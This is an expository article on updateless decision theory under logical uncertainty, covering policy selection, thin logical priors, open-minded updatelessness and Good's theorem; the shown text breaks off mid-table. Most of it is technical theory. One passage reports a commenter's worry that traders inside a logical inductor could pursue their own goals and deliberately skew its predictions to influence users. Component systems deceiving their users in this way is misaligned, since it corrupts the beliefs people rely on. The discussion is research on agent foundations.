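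But the agent gets the prize only if Omega leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged when working out what the agent would have done. If Omega also changed them to match the imaginary digit, it would conclude that the agent would refuse to pay. That change would be very hard to make, because the inductor's traders include every efficient way of calculating pi: known methods, undiscovered ones, ones that run on encrypted numbers, and ones that check their own work and report an error if tampered with. To make them all consistent with the imaginary digit, Omega would have to falsify one piece of mathematics after another. This counts against the hope of finding the missing prior by looking deeper inside an inductor.

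### Averaging over a sequence of problems

The month after Garrabrant's post, Abram Demski asked whether solving the first obstacle would help with the second. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes a trustworthy theory of what would have happened if the agent had followed a different strategy. With such a theory, an agent that knows the digit is even would still refuse to pay Omega, because the theory would correctly imply that it gains nothing by paying.

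Demski's idea was to judge strategies over a whole sequence of similar problems. Suppose Omega plays the game once for every digit of pi, asking for $100 when the digit is even and offering $10,000 when it is odd. Even an agent that knows every digit can see that always paying makes about $4,950 per game on average, while never paying makes nothing.

Under the resulting rule, average decision theory, the agent chooses from a finite list of strategies. Before each problem, it calculates what each strategy would have earned on average over the sequence so far. It switches to the best strategy if that strategy would have beaten its current one by more than a small margin ε, and otherwise keeps its current one. The margin stops it from switching forever between strategies that are almost equally good. Demski proved that in the long run the agent's average earnings come within ε of those of the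 best strategy on the list. The proof assumes that each strategy's average converges and that the effects of early mistakes eventually fade.

The weak point is the choice of sequence. If the sequence contains only the even digits, always paying loses $100 every time and the agent learns to refuse, even though its situation in any particular game is the same and only the other problems in the sequence have changed. Demski compared the sequence to the prior in UDT, since it sets the range of possibilities the agent prepares for, and did not expect to find one that would suit every problem.

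The method also assumes a kind of theory that does not exist. If an early decision has permanent effects, the agent ignores them when deciding. Demski still thought this was the right kind of approach, because convergence to the best strategy in the limit seemed about as much as one could expect from a decision theory that handles logical uncertainty.

### Letting earlier beliefs choose the policy

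By December 2017 Demski had a simpler method, which *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes as "a dirty trick". An agent facing a decision on day n uses the market's less informed prices from an earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the better informed day-n prices as input and returns an action. If n is a million, for example, f(n) might be a thousand.

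In counterfactual mugging, the digit is still uncertain in the day-1,000 market, so paying has the higher expected value and the agent chooses a policy of paying. By day 1,000,000 the agent knows that the digit is even, but the policy already allows for this knowledge, and the agent still pays. If a quiz host might ask for the digit, the agent would choose a policy of looking up the answer in the day-1,000,000 prices and giving it. This avoids sorting facts into those to use and those to ignore, because the early market is only needed to estimate how well each policy would do.

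The method also deals with a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. A predictor puts a large prize in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave behind a small prize next to the box. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can work out whether the box is full before it chooses. Like the AI that simulated its programmers, an agent that updates on the answer does worse, because it takes both prizes and the predictor, foreseeing this, leaves the box empty. With policy selection, the agent chooses its policy using beliefs it held before it worked out the predictor's decision. If the predictor can foresee that choice, the best policy is to leave the small prize behind, and the box is full.

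An agent using policy selection also refuses to pay the termite blackmailer, since no policy changes the chance of termites. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two such agents, Demski thought it plausible that each would cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the one it assigns to the other cooperating. That pushes both towards cooperation, but it isn't an equilibrium, because either player could gain by cooperating slightly less.

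The agent has to add policies to its list slowly. If the list is long and many of the estimates are poor, the market has probably overvalued the policy with the highest estimate. Demski argued that a trader could profit by betting against the top policies, which would correct their prices, but only if the list grows slowly enough for the trader to keep up.

The main difficulty is choosing f. If f(n) is too late, the early market's prices already reflect the digit and the agent refuses to pay. If f(n) is too early, the agent chooses its policy using prices that may be nonsense, and takes much longer to start behaving sensibly. Demski offered no principle for choosing a day in between, and thought it would be surprising if one existed, but also surprising if nothing formal could be said about the choice.

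Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, later asked in the comments why the agent shouldn't use an even earlier market to decide how to use the market of day f(n). The AI safety researcher Martín Soto replied that an appendix to a report with Demski had tried several such levels. They help in some cases, but the earliest market still controls the decision, so adding levels gives more protection against knowing too much but leads to sillier decisions. Soto thought that no general solution was possible, because to choose the right moment, an agent would have to know which information it was better off without. It could know that only if it had already thought about the information or had started with a lucky prior. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. Too much updatelessness could give control of an AI to beings that people don't regard as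 existing, and too little could mean missing out on cooperation.

A different failure, which doesn't depend on f, occurs in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only because it is exploring. Crossing deliberately is safe, but the agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion.
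2. Then it never crosses deliberately, so if it does cross, it must be exploring.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing really does lead to an explosion.

By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion and does not cross. Using an earlier f(n) only delays this, because the early market eventually finds the proof too.

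Demski called the argument a sketch and hadn't checked it in detail. Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, doubted it and suggested looking at a market where a trader with 90% of the initial money wants to cross. Demski answered that this trader would lose everything at once in a market where prices jump to 100% as soon as somebody proves a sentence. He conceded that the proof might fail if prices merely rise quickly.

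Policy selection remains the most successful of the early constructions, but it does little to show how an agent could keep thinking while still following its plans. The early market fixes the policy, so any further thinking about which policy to follow must already be part of it. Demski hoped for an agent that could keep improving its policy and still endorse how it does so.

### What Soto and Demski built in 2023

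Soto and Demski returned to the problem in 2023 in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*. Soto wrote the report during a fellowship with PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. *PIBBSS Summer Symposium 2023* (2023) lists Soto's talk on the work, "Constructing Logically Updateless Decision Theory", for 22 September.

The report set out requirements for a logically updateless agent and added new rationality conditions to logical induction to meet them. One requirement was tiling, which means that the agent does not want to change its own decision rule. In the comments to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto explained the idea behind the formal version as "not needing commitments". The agent should always act the same way as a version of itself that can bind itself to a policy in advance. Another requirement, "no existential regret", appealed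 even to the commenter who preferred to update on computations.

Soto and Demski specified a version of UDT for a logical inductor, which Garrabrant hadn't known how to do in 2017. But in 2025 Demski and colleagues described it as "not a very good one", and the work didn't produce a tiling theorem. Soto also found no rule, independent of an agent's beliefs, for when the agent's later actions should depend on what it computes. As with the choice of f, agents with different priors will decide differently, and they must decide before they know whether the decision is wise.

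### Why belief states are too large to price

Demski and colleagues identify two reasons why UDT fits badly with logical induction. The first is that the inductor's early beliefs are poor, so they are a bad guide to what the agent should have committed to. The second is a problem of size.

UDT builds its policies from a list of possible observations. This list is easy to write for an agent that only watches coins and balls. But an agent that reasons changes its beliefs even when it sees nothing new, depending on which inferences it has had time to make, so a list of the facts it has observed no longer describes its state. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation. A policy is then a function from belief states to actions. For example, an agent whose beliefs are represented by prices might pay at one set of prices and refuse at another.

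To compare policies, the agent then needs a probability for each belief state it might end up in. But a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences on any given day. Suppose that today it assigns them to 1,000 sentences, none more than 50 symbols long. A sentence describing today's belief state would have to list all 1,000 sentences with their probabilities, which would take thousands of symbols, so the inductor assigns it no probability today. On later days the inductor covers more and longer sentences, but the description of its current belief state grows too and is always too long to be included.

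Policy selection avoids this problem by pricing whole policies, which can be short programs even if the belief states they take as input are enormous. But Demski and colleagues want an agent that chooses one action at a time, as in UDT 1.0. Such an agent has to consider suppositions like "in this belief state, I pay", and a sentence that spells out the belief state is too long to have a price.

### Bayesian Logical Induction

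Eisenstat proposed a repair in unpublished work, and Demski and colleagues describe it in an appendix. A sentence is small on a given day if the market trades it, and large otherwise. The number of small sentences grows so fast that no efficient trader can exploit the prices of large ones. The large sentences can therefore have any prices, and the market will still be a logical inductor. Eisenstat used this freedom to make each day's change in prices look like a Bayesian update.

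The construction starts from a logical inductor, Q, that obeys the basic laws of probability. Q gives probability 1 to any sentence that is true by its logical form, and if two sentences are incompatible, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. The construction then uses Q to build a second inductor, P, that obeys four rules.

1. For small sentences, P has the same prices as Q, with some rounding so that there are only finitely many possible price lists.
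2. On the supposition that Q will have a certain price list on some later day, P gives every sentence the probability it has on that list.
3. If the supposition covers the price lists of two later days, P uses the list from the later of the two.
4. Today's price for a sentence equals the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by the probability of each price list.

The fourth rule can be written as

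P_{n−1}(φ) = Σ P_{n−1}(Q_n = *Q*) × *Q*[φ]

where φ is any sentence, *Q* is a possible price list for day n, *Q*[φ] is the price of φ on that list, and the sum runs over all the possible lists. For example, suppose "the digit is odd" costs 50 cents today, and a calculation due to finish overnight will move it to either 90 cents or 10 cents. If each is equally likely, the average is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50 cents, as the rule requires.

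If the price is 90 cents tomorrow, P reaches that price by conditioning on Q now having this price list. P thus treats the result of overnight thinking as an observation to which it had already assigned a probability. This gives the agent a set of earlier beliefs it can go back to and a list of what it has learned since, both of which Garrabrant lacked in 2017.

But the rules allow a degenerate solution, in which P is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. In the example, P would give probability 1 to a price of 50 cents, and the fourth rule would hold, since 1 × 50 = 50. P would then have given probability zero to any change in price that actually happened. An updateless agent with these beliefs would give no weight to any belief state except its present one, so it would have no reason to plan sensibly for the others.

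The beliefs are also inconsistent, because the prices of small sentences probably reflect the fact that prices change, while the prices of large sentences rule out such changes. Demski and colleagues conclude that Eisenstat's proposal is incomplete and that large sentences need further constraints. They also suggest avoiding the rounding by replacing the sum with an integral over price lists that are close together, but this doesn't remove the degenerate solution.

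Even without this flaw, the agent would need reasonable beliefs about what happens if it takes a certain action in a certain belief state. Its evidence about consequences consists only of short sentences, and it has to generalize from them to long ones. Demski and colleagues suggest two conditions that might help. Real-value coherence requires expected values to add, so that the expected value of two payments together equals the sum of their separate expected values. Universal instantiation, which Soto proposed, requires an agent that believes a general statement to believe each instance at least as strongly, however long the instance is. If the agent is 90% confident that Omega rewards every agent disposed to pay, it should be at least 90% confident that Omega would reward an agent disposed to pay in some particular belief state, even one that takes a very long sentence to describe.

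Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work under logical uncertainty. They call their account of these ideas "very inadequate", and they don't prove that any logical inductor meets all the conditions at once. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript that builds on their paper, uses the conditions to argue that an agent's desire to modify itself goes to zero on average. But it assumes the conditions, so it doesn't settle whether anything satisfies them. Its most general result also requires the agent to try every relevant combination of actions infinitely often, at a steadily falling rate. This again relies on exploration, which Garrabrant's examples show can be misleading when somebody is predicting the agent.

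### What a solution would have to deliver

Demski and colleagues use a variation on counterfactual mugging to describe how a good logically updateless agent should behave. Omega's coin is biased, and every possible bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses. The game then goes on as usual, and the agent is asked to pay $10 on heads and can win $100 on tails.

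How the agent should use the practice tosses depends on how Omega makes its prediction. If Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after seeing these same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability of heads, and pay if that probability is below 10/11. At 60%, a policy of paying is worth 0.4 × $100 − 0.6 × $10 = $34, and at 95% it is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it did see and pay regardless, because the coin is fair on average.

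UDT 1.1 gets both versions right with no special rule about which evidence to use. It uses a piece of evidence exactly when Omega's reasoning holds that evidence fixed. Demski and colleagues explain this by splitting the expected utility of a choice into branches, one for each possible observation:

E_p(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) × E_p(u | φ, o)

Here φ is the supposition that the agent's policy responds to one particular observation in a certain way, and the sum runs over all observations o. If φ barely affects the probability of any branch or the expected utility of the other branches, then only the agent's own branch matters and it acts as if it had updated. In counterfactual mugging, φ changes what happens on tails, so the agent doesn't act as if it had updated.

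A logically updateless agent should likewise use the results of its computations, except where doing so would change what happens in cases those computations have ruled out. This would also limit the harm from bad early beliefs, since the agent would act on its current best beliefs in most situations.

Nobody has shown how to get this behaviour from a logical inductor. One difficulty is defining a computational observation, which Bayesian Logical Induction addresses only in part. Another is that it isn't clear what Omega holds fixed when it imagines that a mathematical fact, such as a digit of pi, is different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* proves that an agent never does worse by using information that Omega's reasoning holds fixed, but the proof relies on ordinary probability theory, which logical inductors don't follow.

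The agent would also need a prior to start from. In *Coherent Care*, a later essay that defends UDT while listing its drawbacks, Demski observes that a decision problem doesn't come with a prior, so the agent has to supply one. Demski writes that the main philosophical questions for supporters of UDT include what that prior is in real life and which mathematical truths it should already contain.

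## Which prior an updateless agent should use

The obvious prior for an updateless agent is its own beliefs at some moment, which it then keeps permanently. If the agent fixes its prior early, it commits to judgements made with very little knowledge. If it waits, its beliefs will already include facts that it would have done better to stay updateless about, such as how Omega's coin landed. Every version of UDT faces this dilemma in some form. In policy selection, it arises in the choice of f(n), the day whose market prices determine the policy.

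Thought experiments tend to hide the difficulty of choosing a prior. Demski points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that in descriptions of counterfactual mugging, Omega often announces how the coin landed. Anyone applying UDT then makes up a prior that gives each outcome a 50% chance. Demski thinks this step deserves separate study. Outside a thought experiment, nobody tells the agent that the coin was fair or how far back its prior should go.

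### How far back to go

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), a post that grew out of conversations at an agent foundations conference, reports that updateless decision theorists disagree about which prior an agent should use. The most extreme answer is that the prior should predate the agent. Someone deciding whether to build an agent may first reason about its code, so the agent's policy can affect whether it ever exists. But an agent that chooses its policy from such a prior can't use any facts about the universe, except perhaps those that pure reason can establish. The post argues that this would greatly magnify any fault in the prior, and that a prior would probably be safe only if it contained near-perfect knowledge of our universe.

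One possible defence of planning from total ignorance is that agents that do so might outperform others in a multiverse containing every mathematically possible universe. According to the post, there is no direct reason to believe in such a multiverse, and a practical agent probably couldn't reason about one or have preferences over it. Agents that care only about our universe would also probably outcompete agents that care about the multiverse.

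A milder answer is to use the agent's beliefs from when it comes into existence, or from shortly afterwards, when it knows some basic facts about its universe. UDT is still useful because a new agent can't think through every possible commitment and make the worthwhile ones right away. UDT lets it act later on commitments it would have made at the start, once it has had time to see that they were worth making.

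Ordinary Bayesian agents who start with different but reasonable priors tend to agree after seeing enough of the same evidence, so their choice of prior matters less. An updateless agent loses this protection because, although it can respond to evidence through its policy, the probabilities it used to choose that policy never change.

### Why mathematics makes the dilemma sharper

Someone who doesn't know how a coin will land can sensibly give each side a probability of 1/2. A reasoner that hasn't yet done any reasoning has no such natural starting point. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible", since a logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything.

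Suppose a young inductor prices "the trillionth digit of pi is even" at 95 cents, for no good reason. When Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even and offers $1,000 if it is odd, a policy of paying is worth

0.05 × $1,000 − 0.95 × $100 = −$45

and the agent chooses to refuse. If it had waited until it recognised that distant digits are hard to predict, the price would have been about 50 cents and paying would have been worth $450. If it had waited until it computed that the digit was even, it would have refused again. The best moment for fixing the prior is somewhere in between, and it differs from one fact to another, since an agent will know the tenth digit long before it knows the trillionth.

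Waiting too long also hurts an agent that somebody is predicting. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* observes that an early market's ignorance lets it treat the agent's policy and the predictor's decision as correlated.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects most strongly to being updateless about mathematics. An agent designed this way could follow a bad strategy forever "because it at one point was wrong about math", and the author would not build a robot that way.

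The post's alternative starts from evidential decision theory (EDT), in which an agent prefers the action that would be the best news, given everything it knows. An EDT agent that can rewrite itself would choose a policy for its future self, and theorists call the result Son of EDT. The agent bases its commitments on what it knows when it makes them, including all the mathematics it has done so far. It commits to paying if it hears about Omega's game before computing the digit, but refuses if it already knows that the digit is even.

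The post concedes that Son of EDT may have the same trouble as UDT. An agent that can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation might do so while it still knows almost nothing. It could do somewhat better with mathematics, because each rewrite can use whatever the agent has proved by then, and the agent may need to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should rewrite itself at all. A designer could also withhold the means of self-modification until the agent had learned more, but would then face the same early-or-late dilemma in deciding when the agent had learned enough.

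The problem might be solvable within UDT by using a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is clever enough to judge them. The post raises this possibility but doesn't give an example of such a prior.

### Thin logical priors

An agent could avoid the dilemma if one part of it stayed ignorant of new mathematics while the rest kept learning. *Open problem*, a post by Benson-Tilsen from 2017 or earlier, calls the missing piece a thin logical prior. The agent could compute this prior, which would contain only a fixed set of mathematical facts but still give sensible answers about what would happen if a computation had a particular result. The agent would use the prior to choose a policy, then feed the results of its computations into that policy, as an ordinary updateless agent does with the results of coin tosses.

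The hard part is keeping the prior ignorant. An agent can usually only approximate a complicated probability distribution, and it improves the approximation by thinking longer. With a thin prior, this extra thinking must not add new mathematical facts to the prior. Benson-Tilsen counts a fact as having entered the prior once the prior penalises possible worlds for violating it. Benson-Tilsen would settle for a prior that is "updateless enough", perhaps judged by whether the resulting agent still wants to modify itself.

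But the prior also has to encode what different policies lead to, and has to let the agent benefit from any amount of later computation. These requirements are in tension with the first one, and Benson-Tilsen sums up the puzzle by asking "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?" For example, a policy might tell the agent to factor a large number and use the factors to open a safe. For the agent to see that this policy is worth anything, its prior has to include some information about factoring without including the factors themselves.

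An agent could avoid some of this with what Benson-Tilsen calls a small prior. The agent computes a limited set of beliefs once and uses them to decide which calculations to run. The results determine what it does next, and so on. Such an agent probably would not want to modify itself, but nobody can say much about its behaviour except that it does whatever seemed best at one moment. Benson-Tilsen wanted a prior that designers could examine to understand the agent over its whole life. A small prior would qualify if it contained enough information for the agent to learn from later calculations and the designers understood it well enough.

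A thin prior can include some mathematics from the start, because an agent needs to be updateless only about results it was once uncertain of.

In ordinary probability theory, the standard way to assume no more than one knows is to use the maximum entropy prior, the distribution that fits the given information and is otherwise as spread out as possible. For a die known only to have six faces, it gives each face a probability of 1/6. A thin prior would need an equivalent for mathematics, a set of beliefs that includes the given results of computations and adds no further "logical information". Benson-Tilsen left open what that would mean.

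Existing inductors don't do this. Even a universal inductor, which has no theorem prover, learns the digits of pi because its traders calculate them. Benson-Tilsen describes the traders as learning "behind the scenes". Once they have done the calculation, we can't get a reasonable answer about what the inductor would have believed if it had come out differently.

A commenter thought this hidden learning mattered even more outside decision theory. Some traders might have their own goals and deliberately make bad predictions to influence whoever relies on the market. If so, an inductor's beliefs at any finite time may be untrustworthy, even when it has had plenty of time to work out everything its users know.

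Benson-Tilsen also considered replacing the distribution with a function that takes a list of supposed results, such as "the trillionth digit is even", and returns beliefs about a world in which those computations came out that way. This is more flexible, because the beliefs for different lists don't have to come from one distribution. But it requires an account of what would be true if the digit were different, and Benson-Tilsen suspected that the answer is partly subjective. If so, mathematics alone may not be enough to pick out a good thin prior.

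### Whether a prior can be wrong

If choosing a prior is partly subjective, an agent's prior may resemble its values more than its beliefs about facts. Benson-Tilsen describes the prior as a "caring measure". Observations always leave several worlds possible, so the agent has to weigh a gain in one against a loss in another, and its prior determines how much each world counts.

Dai had explored this idea in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), treating probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and asking what the weights mean. On the usual view, only one possible world is real, and the weights express beliefs about which one it is. Dai found this unsatisfying because it seems arbitrary which world is real, and because most possible worlds contain no life, so we would have to be very lucky to exist. Another interpretation is that all possible worlds are real, and the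 weights express how much one cares about each.

An agent's choices can't settle which view is right, because an expected value multiplies probability by utility. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging one agent gives tails, the winning side, a probability of only 1/11. For this agent, a policy of paying is worth

1/11 × $1,000 − 10/11 × $100 = $0

A second agent believes that the coin is fair but cares only a tenth as much about money it gets on tails. Its calculation is

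1/2 × (1/10 × $1,000) − 1/2 × $100 = $0

Both are indifferent between paying and refusing, and they would agree about every other bet on the coin. In the comments on *Geometric UDT* (2025), a proposal for combining UDT with learning, Demski writes that UDT makes probability and preference even harder to tell apart.

If a prior is purely a caring measure, it can't be mistaken. The agent that gives tails a weight of 1/11 doesn't care much about what happens on tails, but it has made no error about the coin. An updateless agent that pays Omega after the coin lands heads still cares about tails, so it isn't deluded either. A designer who chooses a prior for an AI would then be choosing some of its values, and could go wrong by choosing values that people don't share.

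This view is hard to accept for the early beliefs of a logical inductor. A price of 95 cents for "the digit is even" may only reflect which trader had the most money that day. It would be odd to call that price a value, and odder still to have the agent act on it forever. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post raised another awkward consequence. An agent has to learn mathematical facts, and learning them changes its caring measure, which one would expect to stay fixed. The commenter wondered whether this meant that maximising expected utility was "just wrong".

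Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues, through a dialogue with an imaginary critic, that a prior can be wrong. The critic holds that an agent must trust its own prior, and cites Ben Levinstein's result that an agent that rates possible beliefs by how well they would serve its later decisions tends to rate its own highest. Demski replies that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he is better informed, even if she doesn't know what they are. She can think the same of the beliefs she will have next year. So an agent can consistently regard its own prior as something to improve.

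Demski also argues that UDT needs a standard for priors. In counterfactual mugging, everyone takes for granted that the coin is fair. Yet the coin lands one way or the other, and if probabilities are purely subjective, nothing about the coin makes 1/2 the right probability. Accuracy can't be the standard, since the most accurate prior would give probability 1 to the side that came up, and an agent with that prior would never pay.

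Demski suggests a partly frequentist test for whether a coin toss is fair. We can call a toss fair if it fits naturally into a sequence of tosses where about half come up heads and there is no other pattern that a reasoner of limited intelligence could exploit. Logical inductors treat distant digits of pi in much the same way. But the test depends on which sequence is the natural one, a weakness it shares with Demski's average decision theory.

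### What a good prior would do

Whatever makes a prior correct, it is easier to say how a good one should make an agent behave. The variation on counterfactual mugging by Demski and colleagues, in which the agent watches practice tosses of a biased coin, shows this in numbers. The agent's prior treats every possible bias as equally likely. After it sees h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

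(h + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose first that Omega's prediction holds these tosses fixed. If the agent stands to lose $10 or win $100, it reaches the 10/11 limit for paying after nine heads in a row.

| Practice tosses | Probability of heads | Value of a policy of paying | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads in 8 | 9/10 | $1.00 | Pay |
| 9 heads in 9 | 10/11 | $0.00 | Either |
| 10 heads in 10 | 11/12 | −$0.83 | Refuse |

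Now suppose that Omega considers all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and on tails pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. Take an agent that sees ten tosses and is thinking of refusing only after ten heads. With every bias equally likely, each number of heads from 0 to 10 has a probability of 1/11. Refusing after ten heads saves $10 whenever the final toss is also heads, which is worth

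$10 × 1/11 × 11/12 = $0.83

But it also lowers the chance of winning the prize by 1/11 in every case where the final toss is tails, which costs

1/2 × $100 × 1/11 = $4.55

So the agent should pay even after ten heads.

The agent responds sensibly in the first version because its prior allows for biased coins. If its prior had assigned probability 1 to the coin being fair, the agent would have paid after ten heads in a row, or even a thousand. A good prior is broad enough for evidence to affect the agent's actions. An agent with such a prior acts as if it had updated, unless it expects to gain by not doing so.

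Nobody can yet state the corresponding rule for computations, because there is no agreed list of what an agent might learn by thinking. Even with such a list, the agent would use its prior to judge whether it has a reason not to update. When the critic in Demski's dialogue insists that UDT departs from updating only for good reasons, the reply is "'Prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason'."

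### Open-minded updatelessness

A prior can also go wrong by leaving out a possibility entirely, which is different from giving it a low probability. Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents with this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). They published it with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. They were concerned that an early AI might rush into commitments before it had thought of everything relevant.

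An agent's awareness state is the set of propositions it has conceived of. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan even when its awareness grows. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start, given all the possibilities it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. It revises its prior when it discovers a new concept but does not update on new facts.

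The main example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and can each swerve or dare. Alice loses 10 if they crash, loses 1 if only she swerves, and gets 0 if only the other driver swerves. The other driver moves first but predicts Alice's policy perfectly. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would dare regardless and dares if she would swerve in response, while a crazy predictor always dares.

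Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If Alice's policy is to dare regardless, her expected payoff is −10p. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, both kinds of predictor dare and she gets −1. So she should be willing to swerve if p is above 1/10.

Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor could be crazy. She plans to dare regardless, expecting the predictor to swerve. Instead the predictor dares, and she realizes that it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her plan and crashes. An open-minded Alice works out what prior probability p she should have given to a crazy predictor. If she settles on 1/2, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. If she settles on 1/20, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares even though she can see the other car coming. An agent that updated on what it saw would swerve in both cases.

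Open-minded agents can be exploited. A normal predictor who knows that Alice would settle on 1/2 can dare so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. Macé and colleagues describe a variant that keeps the old plan whenever revising it would allow this, but in the example an agent using this variant has to dare regardless, at an expected loss of 5. They prefer the exploitable version. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would have chosen to swerve anyway.

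The proposal doesn't say how to choose the new prior. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, makes room for the new possibility while keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. But a new idea can change those ratios. For example, someone who thinks an opponent is equally likely to be bluffing or sincere may reasonably decide that a bluff is more likely after thinking of professional gamblers. Macé and colleagues find it attractive for an agent to have general principles for setting priors and to reapply them whenever it becomes aware of new possibilities, though the principles might change as it reflects.

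In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, one critic argued that Alice should simply have allowed for strange opponents in advance. The reply was that she should set aside some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of, which would make bad commitments less likely. But she would still have to decide what to do once she thought of a specific possibility.

Soto doubts that open-mindedness removes the underlying trade-off. In 2024 Soto wrote that an agent gains both by learning and by not letting what it learns affect its plans, and that open-minded updatelessness is only a way to explore which partial commitments look good from our current prior. Acting on a new concept could be harmful, just like acting on a new fact.

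A defender of the approach replied that open-minded updatelessness can itself recommend sticking to a plan from then on, if the agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded could hurt it, such as other agents who would punish it, and gives this enough weight. If the agent knows of no such reason, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded does more harm than good. This is a reasonable defence of the approach as a way of judging policies, but it doesn't show that an open-minded agent avoids the losses Soto describes, and the agent still has to rely on its current beliefs about which revisions are dangerous.

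Open-minded updatelessness has more trouble with mathematics. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the original post on commitment races, objected that the approach seems to assume a clean division between empirical evidence, which the agent removes from its prior, and logical evidence, which it keeps. If so, the problem returns for logical evidence. Its proponents considered an agent that thinks of a mathematical statement for the first time and learns a proof of it at the same moment. Open-minded updatelessness tells the agent to work out how probable the statement should have seemed beforehand, but they acknowledged that "we don't know how to assign logical priors". They saw this as a problem for every theory that needs such priors. That is fair, but it means that open-mindedness can't replace a thin logical prior.

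Demski's 2024 essay extends the idea from new concepts to uncertainty about which prior is correct. If designers had the right utility function for humanity and a working version of UDT, they would still need a prior. A very broad prior would make the AI sacrifice real benefits for the sake of worlds that people don't believe in. People's own prior would be better, but nobody can write it down.

Demski imagines that the designers have narrowed the choice of prior to two candidates, P1 and P2. They can't tell which one is right, but the AI will be able to. If P2 is bad enough, an AI that stayed updateless and gave each candidate a weight of 1/2 could cause an outcome that is catastrophic according to P1. The designers would therefore want the AI to update on which candidate is right. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which beliefs they endorse.

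The label has broadened accordingly. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page, which Demski last edited in May 2026, applies it to any approach that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

A commenter on Demski's essay saw no reason to think that these changes would be safe. An agent's endorsement of a belief is another fact about the world, and other agents could punish it for updating on that fact as easily as on any other. To get clean mathematical results, Demski was willing to assume that this punishment doesn't happen, as long as the resulting theory also behaves "somewhat sanely" when the assumption fails.

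## The conflict between being updateless and learning

Open-minded agents change their priors when they think of something new, so they need a way to tell which changes are safe. Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no theory is likely to supply a general way to do this, because every agent faces a trade-off. Information helps an agent act well, but once its actions depend on a piece of information, it stops coordinating with its counterfactual selves, the versions of it that would have learned something different. In counterfactual mugging, the selves that see heads and tails do well on average only if the one that sees heads pays as though it hadn't seen the coin.

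### Why information normally can't hurt

A theorem in ordinary decision theory holds that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. The statistician I. J. Good published a well-known proof in 1967. Suppose an agent will take an action y, and its payoff f(x, y) also depends on a fact x. Then

max_y E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max_y f(x, y)]

The left side is the most the agent can expect if it acts before learning x. The right side is what it can expect if it learns x and then picks the best action. The right side can't be smaller, because an agent that knows x can still take the action it would have taken without knowing it. If a quiz host offers $200 for correctly saying whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd, an agent that guesses expects $100 and an agent that computes the digit gets $200, so knowing the digit is worth $100.

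A plan made in advance can do equally well. Diffractor shows this in *UDT1.01* with a similar formula, where g is a policy that assigns an action to each possible x:

E[max_y f(x, y)] = max_g E[f(x, g(x))]

This holds only if the probability of x is the same under every policy g and the payoff depends only on x and the action the agent actually takes. Omega violates the second condition. When the digit is odd, the agent's payoff depends on what its policy prescribes for an even digit, which is not an input to f(x, y). An agent that waits to learn the digit and then picks the best action gets nothing, while the best policy is worth $450.

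Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Suppose it is right with probability a, whichever policy the agent follows. Paying is worth $500 × a − $50 and refusing is worth $500 × (1 − a), so paying is better if a is above 55%.

A commenter on Soto's post pointed out that agents can make themselves hard to predict, for example by basing their choices on quantum random numbers. This protects them against exploitation, but they also lose the benefits of being trusted. If an agent paid or refused at random, Omega could only guess what it would do. If Omega guessed "will pay" half the time, the agent would expect 0.25 × $1,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $225, half of what a predictable payer would expect from a perfect Omega.

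### A quiz and a mugging

Now suppose the agent doesn't know which game it will face. It will meet the quiz host with probability q, and otherwise Omega, who runs the mugging with the same digit. Three kinds of agent do as follows.

| Agent | Quiz | Mugging | Expected value | If q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful: computes the digit and updates on it | $200 | $0 | 200q | $100 |
| Ignorant: never computes the digit | $100 | $450 | 100q + 450(1 − q) | $275 |
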